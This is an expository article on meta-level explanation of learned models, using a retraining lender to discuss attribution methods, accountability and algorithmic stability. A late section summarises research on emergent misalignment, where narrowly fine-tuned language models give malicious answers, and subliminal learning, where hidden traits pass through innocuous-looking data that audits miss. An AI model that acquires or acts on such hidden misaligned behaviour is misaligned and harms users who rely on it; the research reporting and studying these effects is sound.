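# Explaining Learned Models at the Meta Level: Input Influence, Accuracy and Residual Bias When Training Data Change

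## What it means to explain a learned model at the meta level

Machine learning derives a prediction rule from examples instead of having a programmer write it by hand. In a conventional system for flagging card fraud, a programmer writes each condition in code, where a colleague can read it. In machine learning, the programmer supplies past cases with their known outcomes, and a procedure adjusts a rule until its predictions fit those outcomes. The resulting rule has a logic, but it is implicit and usually not suited to human readers, as Edwards and Veale point out in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), a study of explanation rights in European data protection law.

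A meta-level explanation is one response to that difficulty. It describes the procedure that produced the rule and the properties of the rule that anyone can measure from outside, such as how often it errs and for whom. It leaves out the internal steps behind each output. This approach is most useful when an operator replaces the rule every few months, because a detailed account of one rule may not hold for the next one.

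### From data to model, and from model to prediction

In everyday usage, "algorithm" can mean either of two mappings involved in any learned model. The first takes a dataset and returns a model. The second is the model itself, which takes one person's data and returns a prediction about that person. Fitting a straight line to points on a graph shows the difference. The method of least squares takes a set of points and returns the line with the smallest total squared vertical distance to them. That line takes a horizontal position and returns a height. Someone can fully understand least squares without knowing which line it will return for points they have not seen.

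Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, put this formally. A learning algorithm A is a map whose input is a dataset of any size, plus a number that serves as a random seed, and whose output is itself a function. With D for the dataset, s for the seed and f for the function that comes out,

f = A(D, s).

The function f is the fitted model. It takes a person's recorded characteristics x and returns a prediction, f(x). The word "algorithm" can be confusing because Luo and Barber reserve it for A, whereas Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, use it for f, the trained object that computes predictions.

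The seed belongs in the notation because most modern learning algorithms draw random numbers as they run. Neural networks start training from random values and process the examples in random batches, so the same dataset can yield different models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, criticise earlier methods for ignoring this. Williams and Schuler (2026), in *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation*, imagine a trial statistician whose analysis finds that a drug has no effect. The statistician reruns the same analysis on the same data with a new seed, gets a significant effect and submits that result.

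Williams and Schuler also give a way of stating how much the seed matters. They call a learning algorithm seed-stable on a dataset D if, for every case x in a test set and two independently drawn seeds s and s′,

P( |A(D, s)(x) − A(D, s′)(x)| ≥ ε ) ≤ δ.

With ε at 0.05 and δ at 0.1, predictions for a given person may differ by five percentage points or more in at most 10% of pairs of training runs on identical data. The randomness of training is also one source of model multiplicity, in which many models are about equally accurate but disagree on individual cases, as *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) documents.

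### A lender that retrains every quarter

Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will default, and it has records of 10,000 past loans. Each record gives the borrower's income, existing debts, months in the current job, missed payments over the previous two years and postcode. It also shows whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. These records are D. The lender chooses a neural network and a standard procedure for training it, which together are A.

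The network contains many adjustable values, called weights, that determine how it combines the inputs. Training starts with random weights. In each round, the network computes a probability of default for each loan in a batch, a formula called the loss function measures the gap between these predictions and the actual outcomes, and the training procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. After many thousands of rounds, training stops, and the weights are fixed and define the function f. An applicant with data x receives a score f(x) of, say, 0.23, and the lender refuses everyone who scores above 0.20.

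A good fit to the 10,000 training loans proves little, since a flexible enough rule can in effect memorise them. The analysts therefore hold out another 2,000 past loans, never give them to A, and compare f's predictions on them with what actually happened. Edwards and Veale note that a system with 90% accuracy on unseen test data should still fail on at least 10% of new cases, and that changes in the world usually make matters worse. Luo and Barber caution that a held-out test measures one fitted model, though people often report the result as if it measured the learning algorithm. Showing that this quarter's model predicts well does not show that the method produces models that predict well.

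The difference matters when a model is retrained. Each quarter the lender drops its oldest loans from the dataset, adds loans that have recently ended, and runs A from scratch on the new set of 10,000. The spring model is f₁ = A(D₁, s₁) and the summer model is f₂ = A(D₂, s₂). An applicant whose circumstances have not changed might score 0.23 in March and 0.18 in April, and so be refused first and then offered a loan. A detailed explanation of how f₁ arrived at 0.23 would by then describe a rule the lender no longer uses.

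The description of A, the list of variables and the testing routine still apply when the quarter changes. Test results such as the accuracy of f₁ apply only to f₁, so the lender has to measure f₂ separately. The practical advantage of the meta level is that analysts can repeat the same measurements every quarter with modest effort, whereas they may have to redo an account of the model's internal workings from scratch.

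### The internal account and the meta-level account

An internal account of the refusal in March would multiply the applicant's five inputs by the first layer of weights and follow the sums through the network to 0.23. Anyone who has the weights can do this arithmetic, but it gives them no reason for the refusal that a person could assess. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), a philosophical paper on AI in mathematics, likewise observes that the weights of a trained network are open to inspection but no human can survey them, while the training procedure is so well understood that beginners often program it as an exercise. Understanding A is not enough to understand f. *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries* (2019) explains that the learning algorithm is easy to write down, but the particular solution it reaches depends on the training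 data.

At the meta level, the lender would instead say that it trained f₁ to minimise prediction error on loans from certain years, and that missed payments affect the scores more than income does. It would also report that the model misclassified 240 of the 2,000 held-out loans and wrongly flagged reliable young borrowers more often than reliable old ones. A regulator could check all of this without understanding the network, but it doesn't explain why the applicant's score was 0.23.

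### Neighbouring terms

This kind of explanation has no single agreed name, and the surrounding vocabulary is unsettled too. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, treat explainability as a part of transparency and observe that other authors do the reverse. The closest relative is the "model-centric explanation" of Edwards and Veale, by which they mean broad information about a model that does not depend on any particular decision or input. They list five things it could include:

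- setup information: the intentions behind the modelling, the family of model, and the settings that the modellers chose before training;
- training metadata: summary statistics and descriptions of the training data, their provenance, and the outcome that the model predicts;
- performance metrics: the model's predictive skill on unseen data, with breakdowns for important subcategories;
- estimated global logics: simplified, averaged accounts of how inputs turn into outputs, such as variable importance scores or extracted rules;
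- process information: how the modellers tested, trained or screened the model for undesirable properties.

The items go out of date at different rates. For the lender, the setup information describes A and can stay unchanged for years. The training metadata describe D and need an update each quarter, while the metrics and the global logics describe f and no longer apply once f is replaced. The global logics are also incomplete by definition, according to Edwards and Veale, because a complete version could replace the complex model.

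Edwards and Veale contrast these with "subject-centric explanations", which start from one input record, real or hypothetical. They distinguish four types. A sensitivity-based explanation tells the refused applicant which changes in their data would have altered the result. A case-based one shows the past borrowers in the training data who most resemble them, and a demographic-based one describes the people whom the model treated similarly. A performance-based one reports how confident the prediction is and whether the model errs more often than average on people like the applicant. This last type is close to the meta level because it uses measured error rates, though for a narrower group.

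There is some evidence that people find subject-centric explanations more useful. Edwards and Veale cite experiments from the 1980s in which interfaces with such explanations helped users complete tasks far better than model-centric ones, even when both carried the same amount of information. But an individual may want both, as their own illustration shows. They draw a decision boundary over two variables and place a rejected applicant in an odd pocket of it, where raising or lowering either variable would reverse the decision. Accurate advice on how to escape the pocket would still leave the applicant wondering why the model had such pockets, which calls for a model-centric explanation.

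Beaudouin and colleagues draw another distinction, between explaining the learning phase and explaining the trained model in operation. A question about operation might be which factors mattered most when the system flagged a particular transaction as suspicious. Questions about the learning phase concern the origin and quality of the training data and, above all, the objective function, which is the quantity that the learning algorithm tries to minimise or maximise. They think a user or regulator may not need to know exactly how the algorithm learns from its errors, but does need to know what it optimises. The lender's case supports their view. If the analysts had set the loss function to count a missed default as five times worse than a wrongful refusal, that choice would explain more about the overall pattern of refusals than a description of how training adjusts the weights.

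A meta-level explanation draws on both sides of this division by combining a description of the learning phase with outside measurements of the trained model, but it does not answer every question on either side. For example, Beaudouin and colleagues also count among learning-phase questions how a model came to give weight to seemingly unimportant features, which a statement of the objective function and the data sources will not explain.

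Other sources divide the subject differently. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) separates transparency of the whole model, of its components and of the training algorithm. It calls the last "algorithmic transparency", a term that covers A but none of the measured results. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, distinguishes "process-based" explanations, which show that an organisation followed good practice in designing and using a system, from "outcome-based" ones, which clarify a particular decision.

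Loi and colleagues give the most developed argument that an account of this general type counts as an explanation. Their "design explanation" covers a system's goal, the mathematical form its makers gave that goal, and the tests and data they used to check its performance. They compare this to explaining a chair by giving the reasons for its design, such as stability and comfort. They argue against relying on explanations of single decisions because the properties that matter most for justification emerge only over many uses. An applicant who learns that a higher income would have brought a loan does not find out how errors are distributed across groups. If postcode acts as a proxy for race, race will not appear among the listed factors even though the model disadvantages a racial group.

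This argument is strong when the question is whether the lender should be using the model, but weaker when one refused applicant is asking, because that applicant would receive the same document as every accepted one. Edwards and Veale doubt that model-centric explanations alone will give individuals much meaningful information, whatever the law may entitle them to. Loi and colleagues accept that their proposal, which serves the public's need for justification, does not meet every demand people make of explainable AI. How good a meta-level explanation is therefore depends on who asks for it and what they can do with it.

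### Actor and forum

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a political science paper about the institutions of the European Union, makes this dependence explicit by defining accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what it did. The forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist, and the consequences can range from a fine to bad publicity. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, but not that they be imposed, because without that possibility the actor is merely volunteering information.

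Under this definition, transparency alone does not make the lender accountable. It could publish all five of Edwards and Veale's items on its website and still be accountable to nobody if no particular body had the power to question the figures and act on them.

Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, apply the definition to machine learning and use it to ask who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. In the running example, the actor is the lender. It cannot be f, because f has no conduct to justify, and Cooper and colleagues list blaming the computer among the barriers to accountability. The forum might be a financial regulator, a court or an ombudsman, and they argue that people who have been harmed, or their representatives, deserve a place in it.

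Some technical researchers now use "explanation" in this sense. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, tested models that locate a smartphone underground from small distortions in the Earth's magnetic field. They took the unchanged models back into a former silver mine 34 months after the training campaign, with a newer phone and a person whose recordings had not been used in training. They explained the drop in performance by dividing it among locations that were no longer accessible, uncertainty about the boundaries between marked sections, and a remainder that they attributed to real change in the magnetic signal. They describe this breakdown as evidence owed by an operator to a forum, and producing it required no account of what happens inside the models.

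A forum that questions the lender will mostly want three kinds of statements. Statements of input influence describe which variables affect the scores and how strongly. Statements of accuracy describe how often predictions are wrong on cases outside the training data. Statements of residual bias describe the differences in errors or outcomes between groups of people that remain after the lender has tried to remove them. Each kind can refer to a single fitted model or to the models that A tends to produce. "Missed payments matter most" may be true of f₁ and false of f₂, so a lender that tells a regulator this has to specify which model it measured or show that the finding holds across retrainings.

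## Why the path from training data to model is hard to explain

A complete explanation of how the lender's 10,000 loans produced its spring model would include what the model would have been if any one loan had been left out. For some learning algorithms, a person can calculate this by hand. For a neural network like the lender's, researchers have only recently learned to predict it well, and only for small changes to the data and with a lot of computation.

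### A case where the path is clear

In a small least-squares example, the lender has records of only four defaulted loans. The borrowers had missed 0, 1, 2 and 3 payments, and the lender lost £100, £200, £300 and £900 respectively. With losses in hundreds of pounds, the least-squares line has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 2.5, so it predicts a loss of £500 for a borrower who missed two payments.

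To find the effect of deleting one loan, write xᵢ for the pair (1, missed payments) of loan i, X for the table that has these pairs as its rows, and θ for the pair (intercept, slope). Let eᵢ be the residual, meaning the actual loss minus the predicted one. The coefficients without loan i, written θ₍₋ᵢ₎, then satisfy

θ − θ₍₋ᵢ₎ = (X′X)⁻¹ xᵢ eᵢ / (1 − hᵢᵢ), where hᵢᵢ = xᵢ′ (X′X)⁻¹ xᵢ.

The number hᵢᵢ is the loan's leverage. It lies between 0 and 1 and is high when the loan's inputs are unusual.

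For the four loans, (X′X)⁻¹ has the rows (0.7, −0.3) and (−0.3, 0.2). Multiplying it by the fourth loan's pair, (1, 3), gives (−0.2, 0.3), so the leverage is −0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 0.7. The line predicts a loss of 7.5 for this loan and the actual loss was 9, so the residual is 1.5. The right-hand side of the formula is (−0.2, 0.3) × 1.5 / 0.3 = (−1, 1.5). Without the fourth loan, the intercept is therefore 0 + 1 = 1 and the slope is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1. This is correct because the other three points lie on that line. The predicted loss for two missed payments drops from £500 to £300.

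Deleting the second loan instead would lower the slope only to about 2.43, and the formula shows that this is because the loan has a small residual and low leverage. An analyst can therefore say which loans shaped the line, by how much and why, without refitting the line.

### What trees and neural networks take away

A decision tree sorts borrowers with a sequence of yes-or-no tests, such as whether they missed more than two payments. The usual way to build one is to try every test on the whole dataset, keep the one that best separates defaulters from the rest, and repeat the search within each of the two resulting groups. Suppose the best test on missed payments misclassifies 1,450 of the 10,000 loans and the best test on existing debts misclassifies 1,451. If the lender deletes two loans that only the debt test misclassified, that test now makes 1,449 errors, one fewer than the payments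 test. The tree then splits borrowers by debt first, so both groups contain different people, and the procedure has to choose every later test again.

The least-squares formula has no useful counterpart here, because most deletions leave the tests unchanged and a few rearrange the whole tree. An analyst can still print the finished tree and justify each test by the error counts that selected it. Bagging smooths out these jumps by averaging many trees fitted to random subsamples, but nobody can read an average of 500 trees the way they can read one. *Algorithmic stability via ensembling* (2026) gives a guarantee of this smoothing for any base algorithm with outputs between 0 and 1.

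With a neural network, the lender has neither a formula for the effect of a deletion nor a readable model. Each of the small updates that make up training has the form

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η Σ ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θₜ),

where θₜ now stands for all the network's weights after t updates, ℓ(zᵢ, θₜ) for the loss on loan i, ∇ℓ for its gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and η for a small step size. The sum runs over the loans in the current batch. What a loan contributes depends on the weights at the moment when it comes up. Deleting a loan from the tenth batch changes the weights after that batch, and this changes the gradient of every loan in every later one.

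The order of training examples can affect the result even in a model with a single weight. Suppose the weight starts at 0 and each example moves it halfway towards a target, which is 1 for example A and 3 for example B. If A comes first, the weight moves to 0.5 and then to 1.75. If B comes first, it moves to 1.5 and then to 1.25. In least squares, further training with shrinking steps would remove this difference, because only one line fits best. A neural network's loss function, however, usually has many low points, and the order of the examples and the random starting weights affect which one training reaches.

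Individual weights have no fixed meaning either. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, would rearrange many of the stored numbers but leave every prediction the same. A single weight therefore does not stand for "missed payments" or "debt" the way a regression slope does.

### Which kind of opacity this is

Jenna Burrell's paper *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) separates three sources of opacity. A company may keep its system secret, the people affected may lack the technical training to read what it discloses, and mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions does not match reasoning on a human scale. Even an expert with full access to the lender's code and weights would face the third problem. Beaudouin and colleagues point out that hand-written rules can also become too numerous and interdependent for anyone to follow.

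Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that skilled people can have about a program, leaving aside secrecy and lack of training. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the program carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowledge of one particular run, including the hardware and the input data. A person can have any of these without the others. Cosmologists, for instance, knew what two standard software packages were supposed to calculate, but found coding errors only when they compared the packages' results.

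Run transparency can reveal problems that nobody would find by reading code. Creel describes how Google researchers generated images that a picture classifier would label as dumbbells. The images included arms, which suggested that the training photographs had mostly shown dumbbells in someone's hand. Similarly, if police arrest one racial group more often for the same conduct, a risk score that relies on prior arrests will have the same skew, and people can detect it only if they know how the data were collected.

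A meta-level explanation provides functional transparency for the lender's learning algorithm A but not for the fitted model f₁, because it does not reveal what rule the network follows. If the lender records the data, seed and software version behind each model, the explanation also provides some run transparency.

Test results do not fit any of Creel's categories because they show what a model does on a sample of cases, but not how it does it. On some leading accounts of scientific explanation, inputs and outputs alone explain nothing, because an explanation must include the parts of a mechanism and the causal relations between them. By that standard, the lender would be explaining its procedure but only describing its model. Creel's position is less strict, because one form of transparency can be enough for a particular purpose. An auditor who wants to know whether the lender trained on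 skewed records needs run transparency, but not an account of the weights.

### Estimating the effect of one example

Training-data attribution tries to do for neural networks what the deletion formula does for least squares. The obvious method is to retrain without a loan and compare the two models. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) treats this counterfactual change as the natural ground truth. The lender would need 10,000 retrainings to cover single loans, and far more to cover groups.

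Influence functions replace the retraining with calculus. Let L(θ) be the total loss over all the training loans, and suppose training has found weights θ at which L is lowest, so that its gradient there is zero. Now increase the weight of loan m in the total by a small amount ε. The new best weights θ(ε) satisfy

∇L(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(zₘ, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε and setting ε to zero gives

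H (dθ/dε) + ∇ℓ(zₘ, θ) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(zₘ, θ).

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. For any quantity φ that depends on the weights, such as one applicant's score, the chain rule then gives

dφ/dε = −∇φ(θ)′ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(zₘ, θ).

Deleting the loan corresponds to ε = −1, which reverses the sign.

The four loans show how accurate this estimate is. If the loss is half the squared error, H equals X′X and the gradient for loan m is −xₘeₘ, so the estimated change from deleting it is −(X′X)⁻¹xₘeₘ. This is the exact formula without the division by 1 − h. For the fourth loan, it predicts that the slope will fall by 0.45, but the slope actually falls by 1.5. Four points are an extreme case. In a regression with six coefficients and 10,000 loans, the average leverage is 0.0006, so the missing division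 hardly matters.

The problem is harder for neural networks because training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, and a network with 10 million weights has a Hessian with 100 trillion entries. Practical methods therefore use approximations. EK-FAC replaces the Hessian with a simpler matrix that a computer can invert. TRAK compresses the gradients with random projections and averages over several models, while TracIn drops the Hessian and checks only whether two examples push the weights in similar directions.

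### Retraining on many subsets

Another approach, datamodelling, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes no use of the algorithm's internal steps. The lender would train many models on random subsets of its loans and record one applicant's score under each. It would then fit a linear predictor of that score,

predicted score = b + τ₁w₁ + τ₂w₂ + … + τₙwₙ,

in which wᵢ is 1 if loan i was in the subset and 0 if it was not. The coefficient τᵢ estimates how much loan i raises or lowers the score. This works for trees as well as networks, but an ordinary regression with 10,000 unknown coefficients needs more than 10,000 trained models. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) spreads the cost by training a reusable attribution model on data from one small language model. It outperformed a competitive gradient-based method on all four test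 datasets.

Researchers score all these methods in much the same way, using the linear datamodelling score, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes. They draw random subsets of the training data, retrain the model on each and record its output for a test case. They also predict each output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset. The linear datamodelling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, averaged over test cases. A value of 1 means that the method put the subsets in the right order, and 0 means that its order was uncorrelated with the right one.

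By this measure, the approximate methods did badly on neural networks until recently. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the influence function exactly. It fixes the seed, the starting weights and the order of the examples, so that the outcome depends only on the data. Every update is then a known, differentiable step, so the method can apply the chain rule backwards through the entire training run. It starts from the applicant's score and works out how that score depends on the final weights, then on the weights one update earlier, and so on to the beginning, adding up the effect of each loan along the way. It doesn't need to invert a matrix or assume that training reached a minimum.

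When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% portions of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their method scored 0.96 and the best existing method scored 0.25. On the language model Gemma-2B, their method scored 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than guessing.

If the seed may vary, the expected squared error of any attribution method is the squared gap between its prediction and the average output over seeds, plus the variance of the output across seeds. No attribution method can reduce this variance, because it does not come from the data. MAGIC avoids it by fixing the seed, which slightly changes the question to what this particular run would have produced from different loans. That suits an applicant refused by f₁. A regulator who asks about the lender's method would need the average over many seeds, which means repeating the calculation for each seed.

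The calculation takes three to five times as much computing as training the model, and the lender would have to repeat it for every test case. That is practical for one refused applicant, but all 2,000 held-out loans would take the equivalent of 6,000 to 10,000 training runs, about as much as retraining without each loan in turn. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computing needed by running the backward calculation on combinations of test cases. Their method, SPELL, chooses a small number of informative combinations and estimates the individual results from them. They tested it on 500 test cases at a time, with a network trained on CIFAR-10 and a small GPT-2-style language model fine-tuned on children's stories.

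| Method | Backward runs | CIFAR-10, 1% removed | CIFAR-10, 5% removed | Stories, 1% removed | Stories, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

A fivefold saving thus roughly halves the accuracy. Even the full method performs worse on CIFAR-10 when 5% of the data are removed, because it extrapolates linearly from the original dataset and the true relationship is nonlinear.

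The scores also come from random deletions, which favor these methods. Adding up the effects of single deletions can give the wrong answer when the deleted examples are related, and it does so even in the four-loan regression. The original slope is 2.5. Deleting the first loan raises it by 1, and deleting the fourth lowers it by 1.5. Adding these effects gives a predicted slope of 2 when both loans are deleted, but the actual slope is 1. An operator will often care about groups of related examples, such as all the loans from one branch. Gunn (2026) makes the same criticism of the additivity assumption in *How to sketch a learning algorithm* and adds that more computation cannot fix the problem.

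Gunn's alternative keeps the higher-order terms of the expansion, which describe how examples act together in pairs and larger groups. It stores random summaries of these terms because the full list would be too long. Users can make the error as small as they want, but halving it takes about four times the computation. The proof assumes that the higher-order terms shrink quickly, and so far Gunn has checked this assumption only in small experiments with microgpt, a minimal language model. According to Gunn, no earlier scheme could reach arbitrarily small error for real AI algorithms.

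MAGIC requires that small changes in an example's weight have smoothly varying effects, and many standard training procedures do not meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could often restore smoothness by starting the analysis a few hundred updates into training, but the analysis then misses the data's influence during the earlier updates.

Even with perfect attribution scores, the refused applicant would know only which past borrowers' loans had raised or lowered their own score, not what the network had learned from those loans.

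### Narrow training, broad changes

Attribution traces a finished model back to its training data. A harder test of understanding is to predict what model a dataset will produce. Experiments since 2025 show that such predictions easily fail for fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller new dataset.

In the first of these experiments, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. As expected, the models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect now called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not occur when the training code was secure or when the insecure code was presented as educational.

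The effect also occurs outside code. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They paired every question with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one, and fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers. On 44 unrelated prompts, all the copies trained on wrong answers showed intent to harm people or promoted illegal or unethical acts, while the copies trained on correct answers did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice first listed robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers led to slightly more of this behavior than obviously wrong ones.

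The same researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many recurring patterns, to look for a cause inside the model. They found one pattern that responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned copies. They propose that the model had learned to imitate such characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens this imitation, because such characters are more likely to give wrong answers, and the model then shows their other habits too.

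They also mixed good and bad data while keeping the total at 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, whereas insecure code had to make up 75% of its dataset. But the internal pattern was already more active with 5% bad data, when the behavioural tests still showed no misalignment. This is a problem for explanations at the meta level, because they rely on measurements from outside the network, which did not reveal this change.

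Later work has confirmed the effect but made its size harder to state. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), the rates after medical, financial and sports fine-tuning were 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, reports rates of 5.88% and 4.52% after training on aesthetic and scatological preferences with no malicious content. An earlier study had reported 4.01% for explicitly misaligned code. Where rates are this low, some of the effect may come from unusual training data of any kind.

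Recovery is also disputed. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues suppressed the misalignment with only 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found similarly fast recoveries, but then traced them largely to differences in the length of the training responses. When the lengths matched, models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly.

As of November 2026, researchers still disagree about why narrow data have such broad effects, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Some favour the persona account, others point to the intent or context that the data imply, and others to properties of the training process. The starting model also matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning to predict its fine-grained alignment scores afterwards.

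Training-data attribution helps partly. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) measured how similar the gradients of 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones were to the gradients of the harmful answers that appeared later. A randomly chosen insecure example was more similar than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model, but only 60.4% for a Qwen model; chance would give 50% for either.

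Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, checked their attributions by retraining. A model fine-tuned on bad career advice had a misalignment rate of about 45%. Removing the 20% of examples with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, removing the 20% with the lowest raised it to almost 55%, and removing a random 20% barely changed it. The scores were therefore informative, but the rankings worked best on the model that had produced them, and a random 5% of the data was enough to reproduce roughly the full effect. Both studies also needed the harmful answers first, so a developer who did not know what to look for could not have used either method as a warning.

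### Data that look meaningless

Subliminal learning is harder to spot in the training data than emergent misalignment, because the data contain no wrong answers or other signs for a careful reader to notice. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate unrelated material, such as sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest, and the student still acquired the trait.

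van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 filtered number sequences per trait. A control student trained on numbers from an ordinary Qwen model named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of answers. A student whose teacher had instructions to favour Trump did so in about 78%. When the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell a trait-carrying dataset from a control dataset, it barely beat chance, with a score of 0.53 where 0.50 means guessing.

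The effect varies between models and traits. The Ministral model showed almost none of it, and Qwen students trained on numbers from teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can also pick up a trait related to the teacher's instead of the same one. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights, and it varied with the size of the added matrices and the instructions present during training. The same numbers can therefore produce a biased or an unbiased student, depending on settings that are not part of the dataset.

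Hadley and Gultepe (2026) conclude in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that ordinary auditing of the data would miss the signal. But they see some promise in gradients, because the gradients of data carrying the signal correlated with the internal adjustment they had used to give the teacher its trait.

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the outcome could be predicted before training. They used four datasets, each with a hidden bias towards pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the UK. Neither a keyword search nor a reading by GPT-4o detected the bias in any of them. Their own method averages the untrained model's internal activity over the dataset, then adds this average to the model's activity while it answers test questions to see how the answers shift.

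The method came close for pandas, predicting a rise from 13.4% to 25.8% when the actual rate after training was 30%. For Reagan, it predicted a rise from 9.4% to 22%, but the rate rose to 98.4%. For New York, it predicted a rise from 75.8% to 83%, but the rate fell to 3.4%. Even these results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers tried a range of strengths for the added signal and reported the best result.

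These experiments are more relevant to a lender that fine-tunes a purchased language model to assess written applications than to one that trains a small network from random weights on five columns of loan data. The small network has not learned any characters from earlier training, so it will not develop a villainous persona. The lender fine-tuning a language model could describe its dataset accurately, have people read every example, and still not know how the model would behave. The lender would have to test the model after each round of training, on other tasks as well as the one it was trained for. A test limited to number sequences would not have shown that the Qwen student had begun to express enthusiasm for Trump.

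## What changes when a model is retrained

When the lender's summer model replaces its spring model, an applicant's score can change because the training data and random seed are new. The analysts may also have changed the model's design, such as by adding a variable, enlarging the network or using a different loss function. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) similarly distinguishes among choices in building a model, noise in the data and randomness in training.

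The lender can separate these effects by changing one thing at a time. Suppose the spring model gives an applicant 0.23. Retraining on the spring data with a new seed gives 0.21, switching to the summer data gives 0.19, and adding a variable gives 0.18. The seed seems to account for 0.02 of the fall, the data for 0.02 and the new variable for 0.01. But each figure comes from a single run, and another seed might have given 0.25 instead of 0.21. A reliable breakdown needs an average over many seeds at every step. Reusing the old seed would not solve this, because the same random numbers select different loans from a different dataset.

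### Algorithmic stability

Algorithmic stability is a measure of how little a learning algorithm's output changes when its training data change slightly, usually by the removal of one example. One standard definition, from Bousquet and Elisseeff, uses the loss. Kim and Barber (2022), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, compare it with their own. Let fₙ be the model trained on n loans, fₙ₋₁ the model trained with the same seed on all but one of them, and (X, Y) the data and eventual outcome of a new applicant. The algorithm has stability β if

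E| ℓ(fₙ(X), Y) − ℓ(fₙ₋₁(X), Y) | ≤ β.

The expectation E averages over random datasets of n loans, over seeds and over new applicants. If the loss is the gap between score and outcome, an applicant who repays and whose score moves from 0.23 to 0.22 contributes 0.01 to the average. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, β limits the probability that removing one loan reverses the prediction for a random applicant, because with only two outcomes a reversed prediction always changes the loss by 1.

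Kim and Barber define stability through the predictions themselves. They call an algorithm (ε, δ)-stable if

P( |fₙ(X) − fₙ₋₁(X)| > ε ) ≤ δ.

This has the same form as Williams and Schuler's seed-stability, but it compares training sets that differ by one loan instead of runs with different seeds.

For simple algorithms, a person can work out stability on paper. Suppose the lender scored each applicant by the share of defaults among the 50 most similar borrowers in its 10,000 records. Removing a random loan can change an applicant's score only if the loan is one of those 50, which has a probability of 0.5%. The 51st most similar borrower then takes its place, and the score changes by at most 1/50, or 0.02. The expected change is therefore at most 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001.

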